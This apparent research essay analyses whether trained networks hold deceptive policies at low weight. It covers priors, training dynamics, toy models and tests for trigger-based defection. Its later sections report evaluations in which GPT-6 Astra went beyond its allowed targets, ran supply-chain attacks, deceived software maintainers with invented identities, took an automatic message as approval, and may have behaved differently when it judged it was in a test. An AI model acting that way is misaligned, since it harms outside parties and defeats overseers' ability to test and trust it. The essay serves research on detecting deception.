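The deceptive agent can have almost any goal, because it behaves well in training whatever it wants. The aligned agent needs the whole intended objective. If describing that objective took 20 extra bits, a prior that halves with each bit would favour the deceptive agent by about a million to one. But the comparison applies only to agents that pursue explicit goals, so it doesn't cover a network that has simply learned to behave well, which would have no $U$ to describe.

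### A redundant circuit under gradient descent

Bayes' rule preserves the ratio between two equally good hypotheses. Gradient descent may or may not, even when no example favours either side.

Take two circuits that produce identical logits on all the training data, with weights that start at 0.99 for the honest circuit and 0.01 for the deceptive one. The loss pushes equally hard on both weights. What happens next depends on how the network builds a weight out of its parameters. If each weight is the product of $\ell$ equal parameters, one per layer, it grows at a rate proportional to $w^{2-2/\ell}$. By the time the honest weight reaches 8, the results are:

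| Layers in each circuit | Honest weight | Deceptive weight | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.02 | 47% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.081 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.014 | 0.2% |

With one layer, both weights grow by the same amount, and the deceptive share rises sharply. With two layers, the ratio between the weights stays constant, as it would under Bayes' rule. With three, the larger weight grows proportionally faster, and the deceptive share shrinks.

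Weight decay favors circuits that need less parameter norm, regardless of the evidence. The circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues describes the final balance between such circuits, but a training run may stop well before reaching it. In the two-layer case, suppose that the deceptive circuit needs 10% more parameter norm for the same logits, and that the honest circuit has already settled into balance with the decay. If decay shrinks every parameter by one part in 100,000 per step, the deceptive circuit's log-odds fall by 0.35 in 100,000 steps and by 3.5 in a million. A share of 1% would fall to 0.7% after the shorter period and 0.03% after the longer one, although under the theory the circuit eventually vanishes.

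A deceptive policy could reuse the honest circuit's skills instead of being a complete second circuit. It could combine them with an ability to recognise tests, which the network also needs for predicting text. Training maintains both the skills and this ability for other reasons, so only the link between them would be redundant and could decay.

The sleeper agents are some evidence that unwanted behaviour can survive later safety training, which tended to remove the backdoor from small models but not from large ones. But Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoor in deliberately, and a policy that arose as a by-product of training might be less durable.

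### Does training keep more than one hypothesis?

All this assumes that there are rival hypotheses for training to weight. Commenters under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* disagreed about that in 2021.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, sketched a safe rule for a Bayesian who predicts zeros and ones. If malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$, the learner should answer only when one prediction leads the other by more than $\varepsilon$, and otherwise ask a human. Paul Christiano, who had raised the possibility of a 100-bit gap between intended and treacherous models, agreed that this worked for Bayesian predictors but doubted that it would carry over to neural networks. He wrote that searching for a network feels analogous to searching for the single most probable hypothesis (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate).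 More generally, he expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy's rule would then multiply the computation needed for each prediction by $\varepsilon/\delta$, where $\delta$ is a lower bound on the prior weight of the truth.

In the running example, a MAP learner gives the harmful act a probability of 0.001, because the honest hypothesis has the most weight. That probability would stay the same if the deceptive hypothesis had a weight of 0.49, but would jump to 0.9 at a weight of 0.51. The deceptive hypothesis's weight of 0.01 therefore has no effect on what a MAP learner does, although it accounts for most of the risk in a Bayesian average.

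MAP learning can also be far slower to recover from bad hypotheses. Cohen pointed out that a MAP learner's error bound grows with one over the true hypothesis's prior weight, while a full Bayesian's grows only with the logarithm of that quantity. If there are a thousand equally probable hypotheses, one of them true, and each false one errs at a different step, an unlucky MAP learner could adopt each false hypothesis just before it errs and be wrong 999 times. The Bayesian's total logarithmic loss would exceed the true hypothesis's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Cohen thought such an unlucky sequence preposterous in practice, at least early on, because most false hypotheses would fail at once.

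Kosoy replied to Christiano that an efficient algorithm could presumably consider several plausible hypotheses without running all of them. She argued that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm and has to be aware of both itself and the world it is attacking. Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write such an algorithm, and noted that the malign hypothesis has only a short list to think about. Kosoy had several ideas but said she was nowhere near a solution. One was to train a second network to make the opposite prediction, then compare how long the two took to train or how large their parameters became. This would measure how easily training could have produced a rival.

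Kosoy had a similar argument with Hubinger. He expected developers to use local search, which improves one model step by step, because it takes much less compute than tracking a population of models. Kosoy did not see a sharp distinction between the two. She argued that any effective learner must approximate a Bayesian, in the sense that it needs few examples relative to some rich prior. Hubinger accepted that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but he saw no easy way to extract the next most probable models if it returns only the MAP (most probable) model.

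Christiano's analogy seems the better description of ordinary training, which ends with one setting of the parameters. The resulting network may still consider several hypotheses. Cohen suggested that training might produce a network that compares several models of the world within a single pass, and the transformers of Shai and colleagues do something like this with hidden states. One setting of the parameters can represent a whole posterior over what produced the text. But the weights in that posterior are part of the network's own inference about its input, and training did not use them to rank policies.

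Hubinger raised a further difficulty with searching a network for a deceptive component. The network's parameters might contain only something like "think up good strategies for achieving X, then do those", and the network would arrive at deception while running. Training would then not have assigned a weight to a deceptive policy, because none would be stored.

### Volumes of parameter space

Another way to make training Bayesian is to put the posterior on the parameters. Let $\theta$ be a complete setting of the network's parameters, $\varphi(\theta)$ the distribution from which training draws its starting point, and $L_n(\theta)$ the average loss on $n$ examples. The posterior is proportional to $\varphi(\theta)e^{-nL_n(\theta)}$. The weight of deceptive networks is the total posterior probability of the region $R$ of settings that produce one. Among settings that fit equally well, this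 weight is the region's share of the prior volume.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how such weights change with more data. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised weight, so a low free energy means a high weight. For large $n$ it is approximately

$$F_R=-\ln\int_R\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\,d\theta\;\approx\;nL_R+\lambda_R\ln n,$$

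where $L_R$ is the lowest loss in the region. The learning coefficient $\lambda_R$ measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as one demands a closer fit. Take a single parameter whose excess loss is $\theta^2$. The settings within $\epsilon$ of the best loss form an interval of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the excess loss is $\theta^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. At a tolerance of 1/100, the second interval is about three times as wide as the first, and at one in a million it is about 32 times as wide.

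This qualifies the argument from equal likelihoods. If the best honest and deceptive networks fit equally well, the terms in $L_R$ cancel, but the log-odds between the regions still change by $-(\lambda_d-\lambda_h)\ln n$. Suppose the deceptive region's coefficient is higher by 2, because deception requires setting more parameters precisely. Going from a million examples to a billion then lowers its log-odds by 13.8. If its coefficient were lower by 2, the same data would raise them by 13.8. Nobody knows whether $\lambda_d-\lambda_h$ is positive or negative. This result is consistent with the earlier derivation, which compared two fixed hypotheses. A region also contains settings that fit slightly worse than its best one, and more data excludes more of them.

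If the deceptive region has 1% of the posterior and training draws one network from the posterior, the 1% is again a frequency across training runs. A hundred independent runs would produce one deceptive network on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. No single network would behave like a mixture with a weight of 0.01 on deception.

The mixture would exist if a developer kept all hundred networks and averaged their output probabilities. Then the 1% would be a real weight, and deleting the deceptive network would have the effect the formula predicts. A developer who deploys a single network has no such average. Studying the parameter space around that network can't recover the 1% either, because it gives at most the size of the region the network landed in, not the size of the other region.

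### Gradient descent as a sampler

Whether a training run resembles a draw from this posterior is an empirical question. The main evidence that it does comes from Mingard and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between gradient descent and randomly drawn parameters across a range of architectures and datasets. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* summarises the wider argument that functions with short descriptions occupy large volumes of parameter space, and that standard training selects functions with probability proportional to their volume.

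This supports the idea that the shape of parameter space matters more than the details of the optimiser, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely deception is. The posterior probabilities came from approximations with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical stand-in for very wide networks. When probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, the estimate for any particular function can also be off by a factor of ten even if the overall correlation is strong. An error of that size could mean that training produces a deceptive network in one run in ten rather than one in a hundred.

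The bigger problem is that an experiment can compare functions only on a finite set of inputs. An honest and a deceptive network that agree on all those inputs count as the same function, so even a perfect match between training and posterior would not show how that function's volume divides between honest and deceptive networks. The correlations therefore do little to settle Hubinger's claim, in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from perfect Bayesian updating.

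### Four circuits and two thresholds

Finding what sets the balance between mechanisms is easier in a network where the mechanisms have been identified. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ fixed Markov chains, each with ten symbols and a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. A network can predict the next symbol from how often each symbol has appeared, or from which symbols tend to follow the current one. It can use these statistics directly, which works for any chain, or use them to recognise one of the $K$ training chains and recall its table.

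To find the circuits, they cut one connection at a time, replacing the vector it carried with an average, and measured how far the predictions moved. They traced a circuit for each of the four strategies:

| Strategy | First attention layer | Rest of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| generalise from single symbols | averages over the text | the first MLP turns frequencies into a prediction |
| memorise, using single symbols | averages over the text | both MLPs use the frequencies and the current symbol to recall a table |
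| generalise from pairs | attends to the previous symbol | the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and copies what followed |
| memorise, using pairs | attends to the previous symbol | the first MLP encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP recalls a table |

The averaged code in the last circuit labels the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced it with the code from another chain's sequence, the network predicted from that chain's table. Linear probes suggested that the code represents the posterior over the training chains, not the pair statistics. This network therefore seems to contain a posterior over sources, but that posterior does not control which of the four circuits the network has.

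Every network first learns to generalise from single symbols. What it learns next depends on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, it turns to memorising them. With more, it abruptly learns to generalise from pairs of symbols. It later memorises the chains if there are fewer than about 7,000, but above that number it seems to go on generalising indefinitely.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper threshold to a limit on storage. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the limit grew roughly exponentially with the length of the averaged code, as long as the code was shorter than a chain's full table of 100 numbers. Removing one hidden layer from the part that recalls the tables cut the limit by a factor of ten, but enlarging the part that encodes the pairs barely changed it.

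A storage limit differs from a prior against complexity. In the log-odds formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, enough training outweighs any fixed complexity penalty if memorising gives a lower loss, whereas above a true storage limit, memorising never takes over, however long training lasts. But the figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how the time until memorising grows with $K$, and a second extrapolation, from the fraction of chains memorised, gives about 5,000. The loss was also still falling slowly in the long runs, so it is hard to tell whether memorising would never take over or would do so very late.

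### The race at the lower threshold

The lower threshold depends on speed. The time needed to learn to generalise from pairs hardly changes with the number of chains, but memorising takes longer when there are more of them. Gibson and colleagues explain the result with a gate $\vartheta$ between two circuits that give the correct next symbol the probabilities $\hat\pi_a$ and $\hat\pi_b$:

$$\hat\pi\approx\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b .$$

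Training moves $\vartheta$ towards whichever circuit currently predicts better, at a rate proportional to $\hat\pi_a-\hat\pi_b$. It also trains circuit $a$ with a signal proportional to $\vartheta$ and circuit $b$ with one proportional to $1-\vartheta$, so a circuit that loses weight learns more slowly. The gate is an explanatory model, and no $\vartheta$ was located inside the transformers.

Suppose the memorising circuit gives the right symbol a probability of 0.15, and a half-formed generalising circuit gives it 0.12 but would reach 0.20 with more training. Training moves the gate towards memorising, and once the gate reaches 0.99, the generalising circuit's learning signal is multiplied by only 0.01. A Bayesian whose hypotheses included the finished generalising one would add ln(0.20/0.15), or 0.29, to its log-odds with every symbol, and would favour it by a thousand to one after about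 24 symbols. Training can settle on the worse hypothesis because the generalising circuit was still half-formed when the evidence came in.

Gibson and colleagues tested this by scaling down the gradient on the generalising circuit's first-layer attention, which slowed only that circuit's learning and left the network's computation unchanged. The threshold roughly doubled. In a separate experiment, they sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

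The first experiment is strong evidence against treating a partly trained network as a draw from the posterior over parameters. That posterior depends on the architecture, the data and the starting distribution, and the experiment changed none of these. With 130 chains, for example, an ordinary network would first generalise from pairs, while a slowed one would memorise. With enough further training, both should end up memorising, because 130 is far below the upper threshold. The posterior could therefore still describe the result of very long training, even if it doesn't describe a network that a developer stops earlier.

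The switch from single symbols to pairs is even less like weighing evidence. In a simplified transformer, Gibson and colleagues found that two weak statistical biases start the switch. One is a slight tendency for a chain to return to the symbol before last. Their theory predicts a delay proportional to $N/\ln N$ for sequences of length $N$, so the delay is 1.8 times as long for 1,024 symbols as for 512. Longer sequences would help a Bayesian, because they make pair statistics more accurate and widen the gap between the two predictors. The prediction held in the simplified model and in a standard transformer without its first MLP, but not for more sophisticated optimisers.

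### When a race looks Bayesian

A race and a posterior can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Both shift the balance towards the better predictor. When two circuits predict equally well, the gate equation leaves $\vartheta$ unchanged, as Bayes' rule would. In both, memorising comes later when there are more tasks to memorise.

Averaging over training runs strengthens the resemblance. Near the lower threshold, at 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks from different starting points. Some learned early to generalise from pairs and the rest had not done so after 50,000 steps, a split like the one among the networks that learned to sort. If half the runs went each way, their averaged predictions would look like those of a reasoner with a weight of 0.5 on each strategy, although no single run's predictions would.

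Fitted constants can also hide the difference. If one circuit learned more slowly, refitting the three constants of the log-odds formula might absorb much of the change. It would be fairer to fit the constants on ordinary runs, then slow one circuit and predict the new result without refitting. Slowing a circuit changes none of the formula's inputs, so the formula would predict no effect, but there was an effect with the Markov chains. Wurgaft and colleagues used other tasks, and nobody seems to have run this check on those tasks.

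Another way to tell the accounts apart is to train on the same examples in different orders. Bayesian updating multiplies likelihoods, so the order doesn't affect the final weights of the hypotheses. In a race between circuits, examples that favour one circuit early can give it a lead that later examples do not reverse.

If circuits compete to fit the data, a deceptive circuit may form too late to be learned. A network probably has to understand a good deal about its own training before it can deceive anyone, and by then an honest circuit may already fit the data and leave little error to learn from. But a later circuit can still replace an earlier one. Between the two thresholds, memorising displaces a working generalising circuit long after that circuit has formed, because it lowers the training loss a little further. A deceptive circuit would have the same advantage over an honest one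 if it predicted the trainers' mistakes, but not if it gave exactly the same probabilities.

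## Test the claim that a network holds a deceptive hypothesis at low weight

When a network misbehaves in one trial out of a hundred, people may say that it holds a deceptive hypothesis at a weight of 0.01. But networks that work in quite different ways can share that rate. Take four toy networks that handle tasks in episodes. Each episode opens with a prompt and has ten steps, and at each step the network either complies or defects. All four contain an honest part and a deceptive part, and all four defect at 1% of their steps:

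- The episode network chooses one part at random when an episode starts, the deceptive one with probability 0.01, and uses it for all ten steps.
- The step network makes the same random choice afresh at every step.
- The trigger network uses the deceptive part for the whole episode on 1% of prompts and the honest part on the rest. It involves no chance.
- The outvoted network always uses both parts and adds their logits. The honest part favours complying by 6.6 logits and the deceptive part favours defecting by 2, so the probability of defecting is $1/(1+e^{4.6})$, or 1%.

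In every network except the outvoted one, the controlling part puts its own act 20 logits ahead, which makes that act practically certain, and the other part contributes nothing.

### The candidate weights compared

For the deceptive part, the candidates take these values:

| Candidate weight | Episode network | Step network | Trigger network | Outvoted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from outputs, single steps | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
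| Upper bound from outputs, whole episodes | 0.01 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.01 | $10^{-20}$ |
| Average contribution to the logits | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gate | 0.01 until the choice, then 0 or 1 | 0.01 until each choice, then 0 or 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the prompt | none |
| Average activation (1 = fully active) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share of prompts where removing it changes the most probable act | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 |

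The single-step estimates agree because the networks were built to defect at the same rate. These estimates assume one component that always defects and one that never does. For whole episodes, the always-defecting component's weight is at most the probability of ten defections in a row, which is $0.01^{10}$ for the step and outvoted networks.

The episode network comes closest to what a Bayesian would mean by a weight of 0.01 on a deceptive policy. It is a mixture over whole episodes, so raising the weight to 0.02 would double the share of deceptive episodes. The step network is also a mixture, but over single acts. In the trigger network, the weight on any given prompt is 0 or 1, and 0.01 is the share of prompts that trigger deception. In the outvoted network, 0.01 first appears at the softmax, as the probability of the deceptive output.

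The table has no row for training because someone set all these numbers by hand. In a trained network, we would also have to ask where the number came from, since training data on which the two policies agree would leave their Bayesian odds at the prior.

### Observations that separate the networks

A tester who can't see inside the networks can still rerun prompts and look at whole episodes. With access to the parts, the tester can also remove or strengthen them. Removing the deceptive part here means having the honest part act in its place.

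| Observation | Episode network | Step network | Trigger network | Outvoted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First steps that defect in 100 runs of one prompt | about 1 | about 1 | 0 or 100 | about 1 |
| Spread of defection rates across prompts | none | none | 0% or 100% | none |
| Ten-step episodes with at least one defection | 1% | 9.6% | 1% | 9.6% |
| Ten-step episodes that defect throughout | 1% | $10^{-18}$% | 1% | $10^{-18}$% |
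| Second step defects, given that the first did | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Defection after removing the deceptive part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14% |
| Defection after doubling the deceptive part's logits | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6.9% |

Two correlations summarise most of this. If trials defect at an average rate $p$ and the correlation between two of them is $\rho$, the probability that the second defects given that the first did is

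$$p+\rho\,(1-p).$$

Between steps of one episode, $\rho$ is 1 for the episode and trigger networks and 0 for the other two. Between separate runs of the same prompt, it is 1 for the trigger network and 0 for the rest. For a real network, $\rho$ will usually be between 0 and 1. With $p=0.01$ and a correlation of 0.3 within episodes, a first defection raises the probability of a second to about 31%.

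The most efficient test is to rerun prompts that led to a defection. Finding such a prompt takes about 100 episodes on average with either the episode or the trigger network. Running it again nearly settles which network it is, because the trigger network will certainly defect again and the episode network has only a 1% chance of doing so. Rerunning a randomly chosen prompt is much less efficient. With the trigger network, 99 prompts in 100 never produce a defection, and it takes about 500 runs of one such prompt before a steady defection rate of 1% becomes implausible (at that rate, the chance of no defections would be 0.7%).

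Sampling cannot distinguish the step network from the outvoted network, because they give the same probabilities at every step. Removing the deceptive part distinguishes them in principle, because the honest part of the outvoted network still defects about once in 740 steps, but a tester needs about 2,200 steps for a 95% chance of seeing a defection. Doubling the deceptive part's logits is far more informative. It changes nothing in the step network, where the deceptive part already always defects when it is in control, but it raises the outvoted network's defection rate from 1% to 6.9%.

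In a transformer language model, chance normally enters only through token sampling, and later steps depend on earlier ones only through the text. A transformer that worked like the episode network would therefore have to record its choice in what it wrote, perhaps in a harmless-looking phrase. A tester can cut the transcript at successive points and sample many continuations from each. The rate of later defection should jump from 1% to 100% at the point where the model made its choice.

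Defections can also cluster without any choice at the start. In the persona account of Marks and colleagues, one bad step makes a malicious character more probable, which makes another bad step more probable. The tester can check for this by replacing the first bad step with an innocent one and leaving everything before it unchanged. If the later defections disappear, the first one was causing them.

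### Attack rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Published rates of bad behaviour are usually the share of runs in which it occurred. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released such figures for three OpenAI models in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the models difficult cybersecurity challenges and a list of the networks they were allowed to attack. They tested whether a model would go beyond its list and mount a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in outside software that the target uses. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools, websites and people. The researchers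 switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

The UK AISI simulations used 100 scenarios, each run five times with a limit of 200 turns. GPT-6 Astra reached the stage of trying to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. GPT-5.5 never reached that stage, though it faced fewer scenarios.

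All the toy networks could be tuned to give 29.2% per run. A model like the episode network would commit itself to attacking at the start of 29.2% of its runs. One like the step network would begin an attack with some small probability $q$ at each turn, and if every run lasted 200 turns,

$$1-(1-q)^{200}=0.292$$

gives a $q$ of 0.17% for Astra. For Sol, the same calculation gives 0.03%. One like the trigger network would attack every time in 29.2% of the scenarios and never in the others. The accounts make different predictions for longer runs. With 400 turns, the constant rate per turn would lead to attacks in half of all runs, while the other two rates would stay at 29.2%.

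Simply extending the runs would not be a clean test, however, because an attack takes many turns to complete. Runs often ended while the model was still failing to solve a simulated CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address, so Souly and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. Recording the turn at which each attack began would be better. Counting only completed attacks also complicates the comparison between models. If two models started attacks equally often, the one better at solving CAPTCHAs would complete more of them.

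In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, Astra carried out the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. If every scenario had the same underlying rate of 29.2%, the chance of 26 or more would be less than one in a thousand, provided that these were fresh runs and not the ones used to pick the scenarios. So no single weight applies to all the prompts. The scenarios aren't strict triggers either. Each was run five times, so if each always or never led to the attack, the total would be a multiple of five. Since 26 is not, at least one scenario led to the attack in some runs but not others.

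Even that conclusion depends on what counts as the same input. The simulating model generates new replies in each run, so two runs that start from the same scenario soon contain different text. A model that always responded the same way to some detail of a maintainer's message would look random to someone who knew only the opening scenario. Souly and colleagues' software can return a simulation to an earlier point, and continuing repeatedly from there, with the earlier text unchanged, would come much closer to the test of repeated samples on one prompt.

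An earlier accident provides some data on correlation within runs. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models when it discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, in 10 of the runs. If the actions had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 18 different runs, so they were clearly bunched. This is not yet evidence of a policy chosen at the start of a run, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and part of the bunching is therefore a difference between models. One action in an attack can also lead to another, since an agent that has created a false account will probably use it.

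### What the attacks are evidence of

The weight that 29.2% implies for a deceptive policy depends, as before, on how often each component would attack. If the deceptive policy always attacked in these scenarios and the honest one never did, the weight would be 0.292. Suppose instead that an honest but careless model, eager to finish the task and vague about its limits, would attack in 25% of runs, and a deceptive one in 90%. Then the weight is

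$$\frac{0.292-0.25}{0.90-0.25}\approx 0.06.$$

If carelessness alone accounted for 29.2%, the weight would be zero.

Some of Astra's behaviour fits carelessness about scope better than a hidden aim. In the ten scenarios, it asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It received an automatic message to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. A policy that was hiding its intentions from the operator would have little reason to ask. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, although Sol attacked much less and GPT-5.5 not at all. But Astra did deceive the simulated software maintainers by inventing identities, submitting harmless changes first to gain trust, and describing its code in ways that concealed the payload. It also sometimes attacked targets it had classified as out of scope, which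 carelessness doesn't explain.

Souly and colleagues then added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks in the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%), which cut the odds by a factor of about 12. The network's parameters were the same in both conditions, so neither percentage can be a fixed weight set by training. The drop could be an update about what the operator wanted, or the sentence could have switched off a trigger.

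The ranking of the models also depends on the inputs. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a simulation that OpenAI ran on 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra appears over four times as bad as Sol in AISI's scenarios and about half as bad in OpenAI's. Both results can be right, because AISI wrote its scenarios to provoke this kind of attack and OpenAI's simulation covered a much wider range of misbehaviour. But if a posterior weight belonged to the network alone, changing the prompts could not change which model had the higher weight.

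### A policy that chooses its moments

Critics of such measurements can object that a deceptive policy produces deception only in certain situations, so the observed rate depends on how often those situations arise and not on the policy's weight. For example, the trigger network's trigger might be a sign that nobody is watching. One can describe that network as an honest policy with a weight of 0.99 and a deceptive one with a weight of 0.01, or equally as a single policy, "comply when watched and defect otherwise", with a weight of 1. The second description matches what safety researchers mean by a deceptive hypothesis.

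One reply is that the mixture formula already allows a component to act differently on different inputs. Suppose a deceptive component with weight $w$ defects whenever it misclassifies a test as a real opportunity, which happens in a fraction $t$ of tests, and the honest component never defects. The defection rate across tests is then $wt$. If 300 independent tests produce no defection, the tester can be 95% confident that this rate is below about 1%. With $t=0.5$, that puts the weight below about 2% at the same confidence. With $t=0.01$, the result is compatible with any weight.

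The reply therefore works only for a tester who knows $t$, a property of the policy that nobody has yet found. A more capable model would probably recognise more tests, which would lower $t$ and make clean results less informative when they matter most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rightly warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on whether the model recognises evaluations.

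Recognising a test can also raise the observed rate. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation, and sometimes gave the simulation as a reason for going ahead. Some of its attacks may therefore have depended on a belief that nobody could be harmed. But Souly and colleagues found that the stated reason was not always sound. In one run, Astra dismissed a string as fake because it was 63 characters long, when it had the correct 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier called real. The simulation may have been an excuse for these attacks rather than their cause, in which case the rate outside a simulation could be similar.

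So the objection works against reading a weight directly from a rate of bad behaviour. It works less well against interventions, because a tester can change the model's apparent belief about being watched and see how its behaviour responds. If the rate of bad behaviour went from 1% to 100%, that would be strong evidence of a trigger, whatever weight the tester had assigned before.

### Policies that share their machinery

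Another objection is that the network may have no separate deceptive part to weigh. To plant malicious code in a project, Astra had to find the right repository, write working software and correspond politely with its maintainer. An honest programmer needs the same skills. The added sentence greatly reduced the attacks but left these skills in place, which fits the objection.

Suppose a network uses 200 components at some step, of which 198 serve both policies and 2 decide between them. Removing any of the 198 damages both policies, so their importance doesn't measure the balance between the two. The deciding components are 1% of the total, but that share is unrelated to how often the network defects. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) warns that for a task as broad as predicting the next token, a search for the relevant circuit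 may return the entire model. Deceiving people over a long project is similarly broad, so a search for its circuit may have the same result.

Bayesian weights never required separate machinery, though. Cohen and colleagues' imitator keeps a list of programs, and two programs that differ in only one line can still have separate weights, because each is a complete policy with its own predictions. The programs only have to behave differently on some input. Shared machinery therefore doesn't rule out defining a weight through outputs, or testing it with inputs on which the policies behave differently.

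The objection weakens the claim that a network holds the deceptive policy at low weight. If the policies share nearly everything, the remaining candidate for the weight is whatever decides between them, and a tester can study that part by changing it. This would reveal a condition that is either met or unmet in the trigger network, a push of 2 logits in the outvoted network, and a probability of 0.01 only in the episode and step networks. A tester can't assume which of these a trained network contains, and a network that works out its strategy afresh in each situation may contain none of them.

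### Different circuits for the same function

The last objection is that networks can compute the same function with different circuits, so a weight read from one network's circuits may reflect an accident of its training. For example, Sun and Toneva cite earlier work which found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to choose the right name when completing a sentence about two people. They also cite a proof that one algorithm can have several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

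The differences may be superficial. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers on the same four-state Markov chain from different random starts. Their parameters had almost nothing in common, but in each network a 3-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional hidden state was enough to preserve accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. These subspaces were nearly perpendicular across the three networks, yet after a change of coordinates their contents correlated at about 0.99. Six pre-trained language models also shared a single direction for making verbs agree with their subjects. Reversing that direction in a model made it write "is" for "are" and vice versa.

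This supports the reply that a claim about the weight of a hypothesis concerns one network, and can still be true if another network implements the same hypothesis elsewhere. The tester has to identify the component in each network by what it does, rather than reuse a list of neurons or a direction from another network.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. Schiffman continued training networks that had learned addition modulo 53, with weight decay still on, and the subspace that carried the calculation grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but a tester had to remove many more to stop a network from doing it, because the network stored up to 26 versions of the same calculation. Schiffman attributes this to a penalty on the sum of squared amplitudes, which corresponds to $\kappa=1$ in the theory of Varma and colleagues. If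 26 equally effective versions each supply 1/26 of the required logits, the total penalty is 1/26 of the penalty for a single version.

In a network like that, removing one version lowers the logits by about 4% and probably changes no answer. A tester would have to remove the versions at once to see how much they matter, as with GPT-2's backup heads, and would first need to know which ones belong together.

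Sun and Toneva compare networks without finding any circuits. They make many variants of two networks by altering parts that don't matter for a task, then check whether the internal representations of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other network's variants. The score is near 1 if the two networks are indistinguishable by this test. For the task with two names, it averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between them. A tester might compare a suspect model with one trained to be deceptive, but would need to know which parts matter for the deceptive behaviour, and a policy that stays hidden produces no such behaviour from which to identify them.

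Schiffman's method has a similar limitation. It finds only directions along which the activations vary in the sample and which also affect the outputs. If a deceptive mechanism is inactive on every prompt in the sample, the activations don't vary along its direction, so the method leaves that direction out, however strongly the mechanism would affect the output once active.
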